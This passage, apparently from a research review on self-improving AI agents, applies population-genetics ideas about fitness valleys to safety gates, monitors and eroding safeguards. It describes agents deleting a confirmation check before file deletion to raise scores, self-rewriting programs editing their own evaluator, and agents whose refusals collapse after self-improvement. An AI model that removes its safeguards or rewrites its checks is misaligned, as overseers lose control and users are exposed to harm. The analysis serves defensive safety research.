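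Populations can even improve more often by crossing valleys than through single uphill mutations. Weissman and colleagues estimate that a two-step change with a neutral intermediate is less likely than an uphill mutation with the same final advantage $s$, by a factor of about $\sqrt{\mu_1/s}$, or about 1 in 32 in the example. A population with more than 32 separate two-step routes for every uphill mutation would therefore tend to find a two-step improvement first. Nobody knows how many such routes a typical organism has, though Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that a surface protein of influenza A evolves in this way.

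### Search algorithms that accept worse solutions

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in search algorithms, and their distinction between elitist and non-elitist algorithms also applies to archives. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* defines *elitist* algorithms as those that keep a certain number of the best solutions found so far and build new ones only from those. The greedy variant of the DGM is elitist in this sense, but the full DGM is not.

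*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches on an artificial valley. Each solution is a string of $n$ bits, and the valley is a path of solutions in which each differs from the next by one bit. Fitness falls by $d_1$ over the first $\ell_1$ steps and then climbs by $d_2$ over the next $\ell_2$ steps, where $d_2 > d_1$.

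The elitist algorithm keeps one solution, flips each bit with probability $1/n$, and accepts the result unless it is worse. It cannot enter the valley, so it has to cross in a single mutation that flips every bit between its starting point and a point on the far side that is at least as good. If that point is $\ell^*$ steps away, the expected time grows as $n^{\ell^*}$. The depth of the valley hardly matters, because the algorithm never visits the bottom.

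The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result. It accepts a drop of size $x$ with probability $e^{-\alpha x}$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes it stricter. A descent requires several such acceptances in a row, and the product of their probabilities depends only on the total drop:

$$e^{-\alpha d_1/\ell_1} \times \cdots \times e^{-\alpha d_1/\ell_1} = e^{-\alpha d_1}$$

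Oliveto and colleagues prove that the expected time is roughly $n e^{\alpha d_1}$, with a small correction in the exponent, plus a term proportional to $n\ell_2$ for the climb.

Suppose that, on strings of 1,600 bits, fitness drops by 3 over three steps and then rises by 6 over four. The nearest point as good as the start is then five steps away. Ignoring constant factors, the elitist algorithm needs about $10^{16}$ evaluations to cross this valley, and Metropolis with $\alpha=1$ needs tens of thousands. Spreading the same drop over one more step would make the elitist algorithm 1,600 times slower and leave Metropolis almost unaffected. If the drop and the rise both doubled, the elitist time would stay the same, but the Metropolis time would rise about 20-fold.

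A third algorithm in the comparison comes from population genetics. It keeps a single solution that represents a whole population, and accepts each mutation with the probability that the mutation would reach fixation. Its expected time to cross the valley also grows exponentially with the valley's depth. Sequential fixation is in effect a non-elitist search in which population size controls how strictly harmful changes are rejected.

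The valley's length still matters for these algorithms. Oliveto and colleagues' theorems require each step of the valley to be steep enough, relative to the algorithm's strictness, that the search is more likely to climb than to descend. A very long and shallow valley would need a stricter setting, which makes the descent harder. Even with a good setting, the fixation-based algorithm's crossing time can grow exponentially with the length of the descent, though much more slowly than $n^{\ell_1}$.

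The advantage of accepting worse solutions also varies between problems. On a different, cliff-shaped landscape, earlier work found only a small speed-up for the fixation-based algorithm. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) describes a case where non-elitism helped only in a narrow range and with very carefully chosen parameters. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) gives a more favourable example, a benchmark called DLB on which Metropolis is significantly faster than a broad class of elitist algorithms that keep one solution. Those algorithms need at least on the order of $n^3$ evaluations.

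### What an archive changes

Metropolis holds only one solution, so it must leave the old peak to enter the valley. An archive can explore the valley while keeping the peak. It also preserves the intermediate solution, which affects the chance of crossing more than keeping the peak does.

Suppose the archive contains a low-scoring intermediate, and each edit to it has a probability $q$ of producing the better version on the far side. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of $n$ attempts fail is $(1-q)^n$, so the probability of at least one crossing is

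$$P_n = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent, this reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 95 per cent after about 300. The formula is elementary probability, but applying it to agents is an inference. The nearest biological parallel is a population split into groups that rarely exchange members. According to *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, each group makes a nearly independent attempt to cross the valley, and in the best case the fastest group determines the crossing time for the whole population.

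In the biological example, a family of intermediates has about 20 chances to acquire the second mutation before it dies out, and then the population needs a new first mutation. With an archive, the search has to find the intermediate only once. After that, the number of attempts depends on how often the search picks the intermediate as a parent. If each draw picks it with probability $c$, the probability of a crossing within $T$ draws is $1-(1-cq)^T$.

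The valley's depth affects crossing mainly through $c$. Under the DGM's selection formula, if two versions have the same number of children, one that scores 30 per cent has 44 per cent of the weight of one that scores 40 per cent. At a score of 20 per cent the figure is 18 per cent, and at zero it is 2.5 per cent. These penalties are mild compared with $e^{-N\delta}$, and with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, the score part of the weight differs by at most a factor of about 148 between any two versions.

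The DGM's only absolute barrier is the requirement that a child can still edit code. If the only route across a valley passes through a version that fails this test, the search can cross only by making the change that breaks code editing and the change that restores it in a single edit.

Storing intermediates also changes how a valley's length affects the time needed to cross it. In tunnelling through harmful intermediates, the probabilities multiply because every family must produce the next mutant before it dies out. An archive saves each intermediate when it appears, so the average waiting times add instead. If two steps each have a 1 per cent chance of success per draw, the search needs about 200 draws on average to complete both. If it had to make both changes at once, the chance per draw would be 1 in 10,000 and it would need 10,000 draws on average. Waiting times also add in sequential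 fixation, but there the whole population must first take on the worse type.

An archive also avoids the competition that Ochs and Desai describe. A successful uphill version draws the search away from the valley, but the archive keeps both the intermediate and the original version, so the search can return to either later.

The number of attempts still grows more slowly than these figures suggest, because more members compete to be parents as the archive grows. The DGM also favours versions with few working children, so each failed attempt that produces a working agent makes another attempt less likely.

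### Where the biology does not carry over

The most important difference is that a language model's edits are directed, which could make $q$ much larger than any mutation rate. A model can also bypass a valley by making several changes at once. Even random mutations cross valleys faster when they occur close together. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* found that bursts of mutation produce multi-step adaptations faster than the same average mutation rate spread evenly over time.

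Directed edits can also make repeated attempts less useful. A frozen model given the same log may propose the same unsuccessful repair each time, in which case the attempts are not independent. Some intermediates may also be dead ends, with no edit that leads to anything better. Suppose $q$ is 2 per cent for half of the stored intermediates and zero for the other half. The average is 1 per cent, but after 300 attempts on each, only about half will have led to a crossing. If every $q$ were 1 per cent, the formula would give 95 per cent.

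Agent searches are also far shorter than the roughly 50 million births that the population in the worked example needs. If an intermediate has a 2 per cent chance of being the parent in each draw and each edit to it has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of a crossing within 70 draws is about 13 per cent. A successful edit as rare as the second mutation in the example would almost certainly not occur in such a run. The results on long-run rates are therefore a poor guide to what one run will find. They become more relevant as runs grow longer or as operators pool the archives of many runs.

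Finally, an organism's fitness affects its descendants in every generation, whereas an agent usually receives one score from a limited test. A lucky or unlucky score can affect which agents become parents for the rest of the run. Noise also lets some worse versions pass a rule meant to exclude them. If parent and child are each tested on 60 tasks and have success rates near 30 per cent, a child that is really 5 percentage points worse would still match or beat its parent's score about three times in ten. A greedy search may therefore cross some shallow valleys by accident.

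### Harmful endpoints behind valleys

These formulas apply whether or not the endpoint is good for anyone other than the version that reaches it. Cancer is a biological example. Gokhale and colleagues describe tumour suppressor genes, of which a normal cell has two working copies. Losing one copy may have no effect if the other is sufficient, but losing both gives the cell a reproductive advantage and can lead to cancer. The cell lineage crosses a plateau to higher fitness, as described above, and the resulting cancer may kill the organism.

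A similar route could exist in an agent's harness. Suppose an agent solves 40 per cent of its tasks and asks for confirmation before it deletes files. One edit removes the function that asks for confirmation but leaves the calls to it in place, so some tasks crash and the score falls to 30 per cent. A second edit removes the calls. The agent no longer waits for an answer, so it finishes more tasks within the time limit and its score rises to 45 per cent.

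The DGM's selection formula would give this intermediate the same weight as one on the way to a useful new tool if both had the same score and number of children. If the next edit were also equally likely to succeed, the two crossings would be equally probable. The agent without confirmation would then become a more likely parent than the original because it scores higher.

The next edit may not be equally likely to succeed on the harmful route and the useful one. A model trained to respect safeguards might seldom propose removing one. But deleting a check is often simpler than building a tool, and an instruction only to raise a coding score does little to discourage it. Storage and parent selection do not distinguish between the two routes, so any difference would have to come from the model's tendencies, a score that includes safety, or a separate gate. A strict gate could block the harmful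 route at its first step, but it might also block the only route to something useful.

Deleting every low-scoring child would block some harmful endpoints as well as some useful ones, because both can depend on low-scoring ancestors. It would not stop a harmful change that raises the score immediately.

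## When does passing every step guarantee a safe endpoint?

A gate that tests safety directly can ignore the benchmark score. It can block harmful changes even when they score well, and it can admit low-scoring versions so that the search can still cross fitness valleys. Whether applying such a gate to every modification makes the endpoint safe depends on what the gate establishes about each child.

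### The argument by induction

Suppose the founder has a safety property, such as never deleting a file without confirmation. Suppose also that the gate accepts a child only if the assembled agent, with the change in place, still has the property, and that it never makes a mistake when it accepts. The founder's children then have the property, and so do all later versions. If $S(a)$ means that version $a$ has the property, and $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_n$ is a lineage, then

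$$S(a_0) \quad\text{and}\quad S(a_i) \Rightarrow S(a_{i+1}) \text{ for every accepted step}$$

together give $S(a_n)$, however long the lineage is.

This argument does not depend on the benchmark score. In the small archive described earlier, C solves only 10 per cent of its tasks, but if C and its child E both still ask for confirmation before deleting files, the dip in score between A and E does not affect whether E is safe. The argument covers only properties of a single agent, so it does not rule out hazards that arise when several versions run together.

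A gate can secure each step by testing the child or by showing that the change could not remove the safety property from any agent that has it. If the gate tests each child reliably, the endpoint's own test is enough to show that it is safe, though the earlier tests still matter because the intermediate versions also run. If the gate checks only the changes, the argument that the endpoint is safe requires a safe founder and a correct approval at every step since. One wrong approval undermines that argument for all later descendants.

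### Where step checks work

Formal proof comes closest to what the argument needs. In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a planner model writes agent programs in a language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies hard constraints for the whole program, and each call to a language model inside it has its own contract. The program samples outputs from the model until one satisfies the contract. If none does, it returns a fallback that the verifier has already checked. The verifier then proves that the whole program meets the user's constraints for every valid input and every setting of the model's parameters, so later fine-tuning cannot undo the guarantee.

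Performance is a separate, softer objective. Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs satisfy the constraints and still do very badly at the task, so the gate allows the search to pass through poorly performing programs. The best programs did well. On a benchmark of airline customer service, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B completed 52.6 per cent of tasks without breaking any of the formal policy rules. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke such policies in 68 to 76 per cent of interactions.

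The guarantee covers only properties that somebody has written as constraints. A program can check whether a customer is eligible for a refund, but nobody has a comparable program for checking whether an agent is misleading the customer.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite the workflow and tools they use to prove theorems, but a fixed program that they cannot edit runs the proof checker, Lean. A theorem therefore counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof, whichever descendant wrote it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this arrangement with a general argument. In its model, a self-rewriting program can rewrite any region of its source code, including the evaluator, through some sequence of viable changes. A safety rule inside the code can therefore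 disappear, and only an external boundary can preserve it unconditionally.

Even an external gate that never accepts a bad change has to reject some good ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always halts can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, including a safety score. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, and hiding its code only makes such a candidate harder to construct. The theorem does not apply to gates that consult a human.

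Only wrong acceptances can break the induction. A gate that requires a proof with every change makes none, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. In an archive, some of the rejected versions could have led to better ones.

### Small losses and untested behaviour

Most gates rely on tests, and a common design compares the child with its parent and allows for some noise. Suppose the founder refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, and the gate accepts any child whose refusal rate is at most half a percentage point below its parent's. After 20 steps the refusal rate could be down to 89 per cent even though every step passed, because the gate tests only whether each version is nearly as safe as the one before it, and the small drops can accumulate.

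A fixed standard avoids this problem. If the gate requires every child to refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful requests, it will accept the first eight losses and reject the ninth. Real gates can only estimate these rates, and the errors accumulate over many checks. The refusal rate may also stay the same when an agent loses a backup safeguard, because another safeguard still covers the same requests.

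Tests can also miss the behaviour that matters. Moser and colleagues show this with an example that has a set of tasks and a time limit. Each change makes the agent fast on one more task but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. With six tasks, the results are as follows.

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0 | 6 |
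| After 1 change | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 3 |

In the example, the gate measures an improvement at every step while the agent's real ability halves, even though there is no adversary and no candidate runs the gate on itself. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the loss.

Their example concerns ability, but the same could plausibly happen with safety. If the gate uses only short conversations, a series of changes could make an agent refuse more harmful requests in short conversations but fewer in long ones. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a gate shows compliance only with the requirements the gate represents. They recommend checking an agent when it changes and again when it uses what has changed.

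### Harm hidden by incompetence

A version can also pass a safety test because it is too weak to do harm. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in a fraction $h$ of risky situations and succeeds with probability $c$. A test that counts only completed harm measures roughly $hc$. If $h$ is 20 per cent and $c$ is 10 per cent, the test finds harm in 2 per cent of cases, and the agent passes a gate with a limit of 5 per cent. An edit made only to repair the agent's tool calls might then raise $c$ to 90 per cent, which would raise the rate of harm to 18 per cent.

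When an archive keeps weak versions as parents, later edits often repair whatever made them weak, which creates more chances for a repair to activate a harmful tendency introduced by an earlier change. A gate that reviews only the repair will miss the harm, because the repair itself is a harmless fix to some tool calls. Thorough tests of the repaired child will find the harm, but possibly many steps after the change that caused it. Even then, rejecting the child leaves the harmful tendency in its parent, which can go on producing children.

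Applying this to archives is an inference, because the evidence comes from other kinds of agents. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real phone use when the next action could be unsafe. For example, a subscription page appears when the user has asked for a song, and the safe action is to ask before paying. Tang and colleagues recorded whether each agent took the safe action, the unsafe action or neither, for instance by tapping somewhere irrelevant. Their main analysis used 684 of these moments, and the table gives the results for four of the agents.

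| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM did no harm in 90.5 per cent of cases but made the safe choice in only 19 per cent. A gate that counted only unsafe actions would still rank it slightly ahead of Gemini.

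In a subset of 200 cases, Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots that some of the agents relied on. The average share of cases in which the agents did neither rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent, and the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent. Restoring the screenshots would resemble a repair, yet agents with them acted unsafely about three times as often as agents without them.

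Across the eight agents, general skill at using a phone had a correlation of 0.906 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.239 with choosing the safe action when acting. Repairing a weak agent will therefore probably make it act more often, and its earlier harmlessness is weak evidence that it will then choose safely. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight agents, built on different models, and they don't measure how a single agent changes as it improves.

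Studies of other agents also suggest that some apparent safety comes from incompetence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases. The WASP paper describes the agents' remaining protection as largely "security by incompetence", because they often failed to complete what the attacker wanted. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) finds that agents may avoid harm on more complex tasks because they plan badly.

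The closest evidence on self-improving agents comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents with frozen models collect notes from harmless tasks, then gave the agents harmful tasks. With notes from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, rose from 37 to 50 per cent. In a related experiment where notes accumulated during use, the rate reached 51 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when the researchers replaced the notes with equally long instructions, so the increase was due to the content of the notes and not just the longer prompt.

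Annotators then examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes had encouraged the agent to act. In a minority, the notes had mainly fixed formatting errors in the agent's output that had previously stopped it from completing the task. These fixes accounted for 18 to 39 per cent of the cases on a benchmark of household tasks, depending on the model, and zero to 17 per cent on BrowserART. Zhao and colleagues studied changes to memory, not to code, but in these cases an ordinary repair enabled harm that the agent's incompetence had prevented.

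A gate can partly correct for incompetence by using the share of relevant actions that are safe, as in the last column of the table. But weak agents complete few such actions, so the estimate is imprecise. In the example above, 100 tests of the weak version would yield only about ten completed actions, and an estimate of 20 per cent based on ten actions has a standard error of about 13 points. Testers could instead temporarily repair whatever is broken in the agent before running the safety tests.

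### Valleys in performance and valleys in safety

A fitness valley is a dip in a lineage's score. Safety can dip in the same way, so that the intermediate versions are unsafe but the endpoint is safe. The table gives three invented examples, each with a pair of changes.

| Changes present | A new tool, and instructions for using it | A new log format, and a monitor that reads it | A new authorised user, and a new bank account |
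|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40%, safe | 40%, safe | 40%, safe |
| First only | 30%, safe | 42%, unsafe | 43%, safe |
| Second only | 39%, safe | 41%, unsafe | 42%, safe |
| Both | 50%, safe | 45%, safe | 46%, unsafe |

Performance drops when either the tool or its instructions are added alone, then rises once both are present. A rule against lower scores would therefore block adding them one at a time in either order, while a safety gate would allow both orders.

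Changing only the log format or only the monitor leaves the agent unmonitored, because the old monitor cannot read the new logs and the new monitor cannot read the old ones. A strict safety gate rejects each change on its own, although the two together are safe. Passing every step is therefore not necessary for a safe endpoint, and a strict gate can keep the agent from reaching one. The developer could avoid the unsafe intermediate step by making both changes in one edit, or by first adding a monitor that reads both formats.

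In the example of the authorised user and the bank account, the score rises at each step. Each change is safe alone, but together they give the new user access to the account. A gate that tests each change separately against the founder will approve both. Testing the assembled agent can catch the problem at the second step, but only if a test involves both that user and that account.

All three examples involve epistasis. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* uses the term *sign epistasis* for cases where a mutation is harmful in one genetic background and beneficial in another. The log format example resembles reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint* describes this in yeast, for mutations that affect how glucose is transported into the cell. The bank account example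 is closer to a case in *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography*, where disabling two genes that can substitute for each other does far more damage than expected from the effects of disabling each one alone.

### Experiments on changes that are unsafe only together

The bank example is adapted from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the DGM's creators. They looked for such failures in updates that agents had generated themselves. They used four existing self-improvement methods to generate updates to the memory, prompts, skills and tools of a single harness, and the agent ran on the frozen model Qwen3-32B throughout. They used no malicious updates or attacks.

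For each user request, the researchers took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran four configurations:

- the original harness;
- the harness with only the first update;
- the harness with only the second update;
- the harness with both.

They called each set of four configurations a panel. A panel was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update, on its own, left the agent safe and still able to do the task. They counted a failure if the agent with both updates committed a violation that did not occur in the other three configurations. They also inspected its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the violation depended on both updates.

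| Benchmark | Panels | Eligible | Unsafe only in combination | Share of eligible panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

These 43 failures show that two updates can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together. Zhang and colleagues constructed the panels rather than sampling them from a running archive, so the percentages do not show how often this would happen in one. They state that they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system.

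The panels also overlap heavily. The 600 AgentDojo panels combine 60 variants of a single refund-calculation request with ten prompt or memory updates and one tool update, so all 22 failures involve the same new tool. Even if the 11 Agent-SafetyBench panels were independent, their two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Agent Security Bench panels cover ten agents in fields such as law, medicine and aerospace. Each agent gained a tool that could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts down a system. Random variation matters most here because the failure rate is so low. If an agent acted unsafely in 1.5 per cent of runs regardless of its updates, about 1.5 per cent of eligible panels would fail only in the joint configuration by chance. The evidence that these failures are real interactions therefore depends on inspecting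 the tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues then tested groups of three updates, running all eight configurations for each group. A group was eligible only if the original harness, all three single updates and all three pairs were safe and could still do the task. Of 138 eligible groups on AgentDojo, 15 became unsafe with all three updates, as did 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. A gate that checked every change and every pair of changes would pass all 18 of these groups.

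A lineage usually adds its changes in sequence, so a gate that tests the assembled child would test the second update with the first already in place. This is stronger than testing updates separately. But when Zhang and colleagues tried SHE, an existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness after an update, it still missed 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo, 1 of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 5 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. Whole-harness evaluation covers only the interactions that its test tasks trigger.

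### The cost of checking combinations

An endpoint has only one harness, but more than one combination of changes needs checking. The agent retrieves a memory or uses a tool only when a task calls for it, so the combination of changes that affects its behavior varies from task to task.

If a harness has $d$ kinds of component, each with $n$ stored items, the number of ways to combine items from at least two kinds is

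$$\sum_{k=2}^{d}\binom{d}{k}n^k$$

Zhang and colleagues divide the harness into three kinds of items: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. With $n$ items of each kind, the formula for the number of combinations becomes $3n^2+n^3$. This gives 1,300 combinations for ten items of each kind and 1.03 million for 100 of each. Adding one item creates 120 new combinations in the smaller harness and 10,200 in the larger one.

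The count includes at most one item of each kind, so it leaves out interactions between two memories or two skills. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that individually harmless skills can lower an agent's success rate when it has them together. Zhao and colleagues found that agents behaved less safely when they retrieved more notes at once, even though each note was harmless.

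To avoid checking every combination, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor around a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. Each item in the harness is a node, and each link joins items that might interact in a way that matters for safety. The monitor works in three stages:

1. When an update adds an item, the software looks at existing items within three steps of it in the network and proposes possible interactions.
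2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones.
3. While the agent runs, the monitor keeps track of which items are active. Once every item in a link is active, it checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

The table compares the failures that remained under each method.

| Method | AgentDojo (157 panels) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
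| No safeguard | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| HarnessLens, which tests selected changes | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| SHE, which re-evaluates the whole harness | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor did nearly as well as checking every action, but checked only 20 to 34 per cent of them. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking everything. Searching only two steps away in the network doubled the remaining AgentDojo failures from two to four. Searching four steps away left two failures and raised the share of actions checked from 34 to 48 per cent.

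These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work elsewhere, because its safety check used the same criteria as the benchmark that scored it. Outside a benchmark, nobody has such an exact definition of a violation. The monitor can also miss an interaction that is not in its network.

A monitor of this kind protects an agent while it runs but does not show that the version itself is safe. If somebody deploys the version without the monitor, the dangerous combination is still there. An operator who relies on the monitor would have to treat it as part of the assembled agent and keep it where the agent cannot edit it.

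### Merging branches

Merging two branches of an archive creates many combinations that no gate has tested. Evolutionary biologists study a similar problem in hybrids. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes two populations that descend from an ancestor with the genes *ab*. One evolves into *Ab* and the other into *aB*, and both are healthy. A hybrid can inherit *A* and *B* together, a combination that neither population has had. If the combination is harmful, biologists call it a Dobzhansky-Muller incompatibility.

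The number of untested pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of genetic differences between the populations. According to *Maximization through optimization?*, three-way incompatibilities should grow with the cube. The paper cites evidence from fruit flies and tomatoes that incompatibilities accumulate faster than the differences, but notes that a re-analysis gives reason for caution in interpreting this.

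Suppose two branches of an archive have each accumulated 10 changes since their common ancestor, and a gate tested every version along the way. If a developer merges the two endpoints and keeps all 20 changes, the result contains 100 pairs and 900 groups of three that include changes from both branches, none of which were present in any earlier version.

Most of them will be harmless, but some are much more likely to cause trouble than others. *Darwinism for the Genomic Age* argues that genes with related functions are more likely to be incompatible, and gives two examples that suggest what to look for in a harness. If each population has silenced a different copy of a duplicated gene, a hybrid can inherit both silenced copies and lose the function. Similarly, if one branch has removed the first of two confirmation checks and another branch has removed the second, the merged agent may have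 neither. A hybrid can also inherit a harmful mutation without the mutation that compensated for it, just as a merge might take a new log format from one branch without the monitor that reads it.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, which lets an agent adapt ideas from another lineage, raises a milder form of this problem. The model rewrites the idea to fit the receiving agent, which may remove some conflicts and introduce others. The induction can continue through a merge or a borrowed idea only if the gate tests the resulting agent, because two safe parents can produce an unsafe child. The most likely conflicts involve safeguards that both branches have modified and changes that depend on another change from the same branch, so tests could target these first.

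## Can safeguards wear away while every test is passed?

An agent can lose a backup safeguard and still pass every safety test if another safeguard prevents the same harm. If a search keeps removing backups, the agent comes to depend on its last safeguard, and one more edit or a change of model can make it unsafe. Researchers have produced this effect in controlled experiments where every new version had to pass a safety gate. Many self-improving agents have no safety gate, and tests of them show that safety can fall sharply even when nobody attacks them.

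### Safety losses without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents that improved themselves by retraining their model, collecting memories, building tools or rewriting their workflow. In one memory experiment, a coding agent with a frozen model worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before the experiment to 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9 per cent.

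In the workflow experiment, a program improved how an agent solved harmless coding exercises over 20 iterations, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow, which generated three answers and selected one, looked innocuous, but for harmful requests the selection step could favour a more detailed and more dangerous answer.

Tools built for one task created risks in the next. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models on 25 pairs of similar tasks, where a tool built for the first task could be unsafe in the second. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases.

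Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to its logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

A later benchmark, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), compares each self-improving agent with a copy that cannot change itself. It contains 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant. The agent first adapts to ordinary requests, then the researchers freeze it and test its safety on later tasks. One agent, for example, built a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked, instead of by default.

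The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged copies failed none. This contrast is partly a product of the method, because a search program rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the self-improving agent failed. Across all the tasks the program tried, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 per cent) and the copies 833 times (24 per cent). This comparison is fairer but probably still overstates the usual difference, since the program was searching for failures throughout.

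In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when some of the earlier tasks were malicious. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, skills saved from those tasks caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests.

In these comparisons, the agents could keep a change without passing a safety test. The results therefore show that self-improvement can damage safety when nobody checks for it, but not how well requiring such a test would prevent the damage.

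### Counting the safeguards an agent can lose

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) describes experiments on gates. Most of the detailed results come from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent has notes containing login credentials, and in some tasks the note for the app it needs contains another user's working credentials. A program records harm if the agent uses them for anything beyond logging in, or changes the other user's account. The harness starts with four written safeguards:

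- The *owner label* puts the owner's name on every note.
- The *credential check* tells the agent to look up its user's own credentials and to use a noted credential only if it matches.
- The *account check* tells the agent to confirm, after logging in, that the account belongs to its user.
- The *general rule* tells the agent to use only its user's credentials and never to act on someone else's account.

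The researchers measured harm with all 16 subsets of these safeguards. They called a harness protected if the agent caused harm in at most 5 per cent of the trap tasks. The table shows some results for their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Safeguards present | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.0% | 2 |
| Owner label only | 0.0% | 1 |
| Credential check only | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% | 0 |
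| General rule only | 16.7% | 0 |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The *margin* is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would make the agent unsafe. If $T$ is the set of safeguards present, $h(T')$ is the harm rate with only the subset $T'$, and $\tau$ is the 5 per cent limit, the margin is

$$m(T)=\min\{\,|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>\tau\,\}$$

where $|T\setminus T'|$ is the number of safeguards removed to get from $T$ to $T'$. The full harness has a margin of 2. Removing any single safeguard leaves it protected, but removing both the owner label and the credential check raises harm to 5.8 per cent, just above the limit. A harness with only the owner label is equally safe in an ordinary test, but has a margin of 1.

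The exact margin depends on what counts as harm. The account check makes the agent look at the account it has just opened, and the program counts this as misuse when the account belongs to someone else. If the program did not count these looks, the full harness would have a margin of 3. The researchers found that this would not change their conclusions.

### Why tests miss the loss of a backup

Suppose an edit deletes the owner label while the credential check remains. The agent still refuses to use the wrong credentials, so parent and child behave almost identically in the trap tasks. So and colleagues call such a deletion *masked*. Both versions are protected, which means the deletion can add new harm in at most 5 per cent of trap tasks. A gate that runs $k$ independent trap tasks will therefore detect it with a probability of at most

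$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

or 19 per cent for four tasks. The measured increase was smaller than the limit allows. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6 per cent of trap tasks, so four tasks would reveal one about 6 per cent of the time. Deletions that left it unprotected caused new harm in 42.2 per cent.

More testing helps only up to a point. It would take about 200 trap tasks per edit to catch new harm of 0.8 per cent four times out of five. Even then, the child would be within the 5 per cent limit, so a gate that applied that limit would accept it. The child has lost the ability to stay safe after another failure, and no test of the intact child measures that.

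The researchers tested how gates handle such deletions by running 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, in AppWorld and in OpsSim, a simulated service where an agent clears old cache and lock entries. In 393 of the loops, each generation deleted one of the remaining safeguards at random, and the gate decided whether to keep the result. Loops usually lasted eight generations. The gate compared parent and child on 40 tasks, about four of which were trap tasks.

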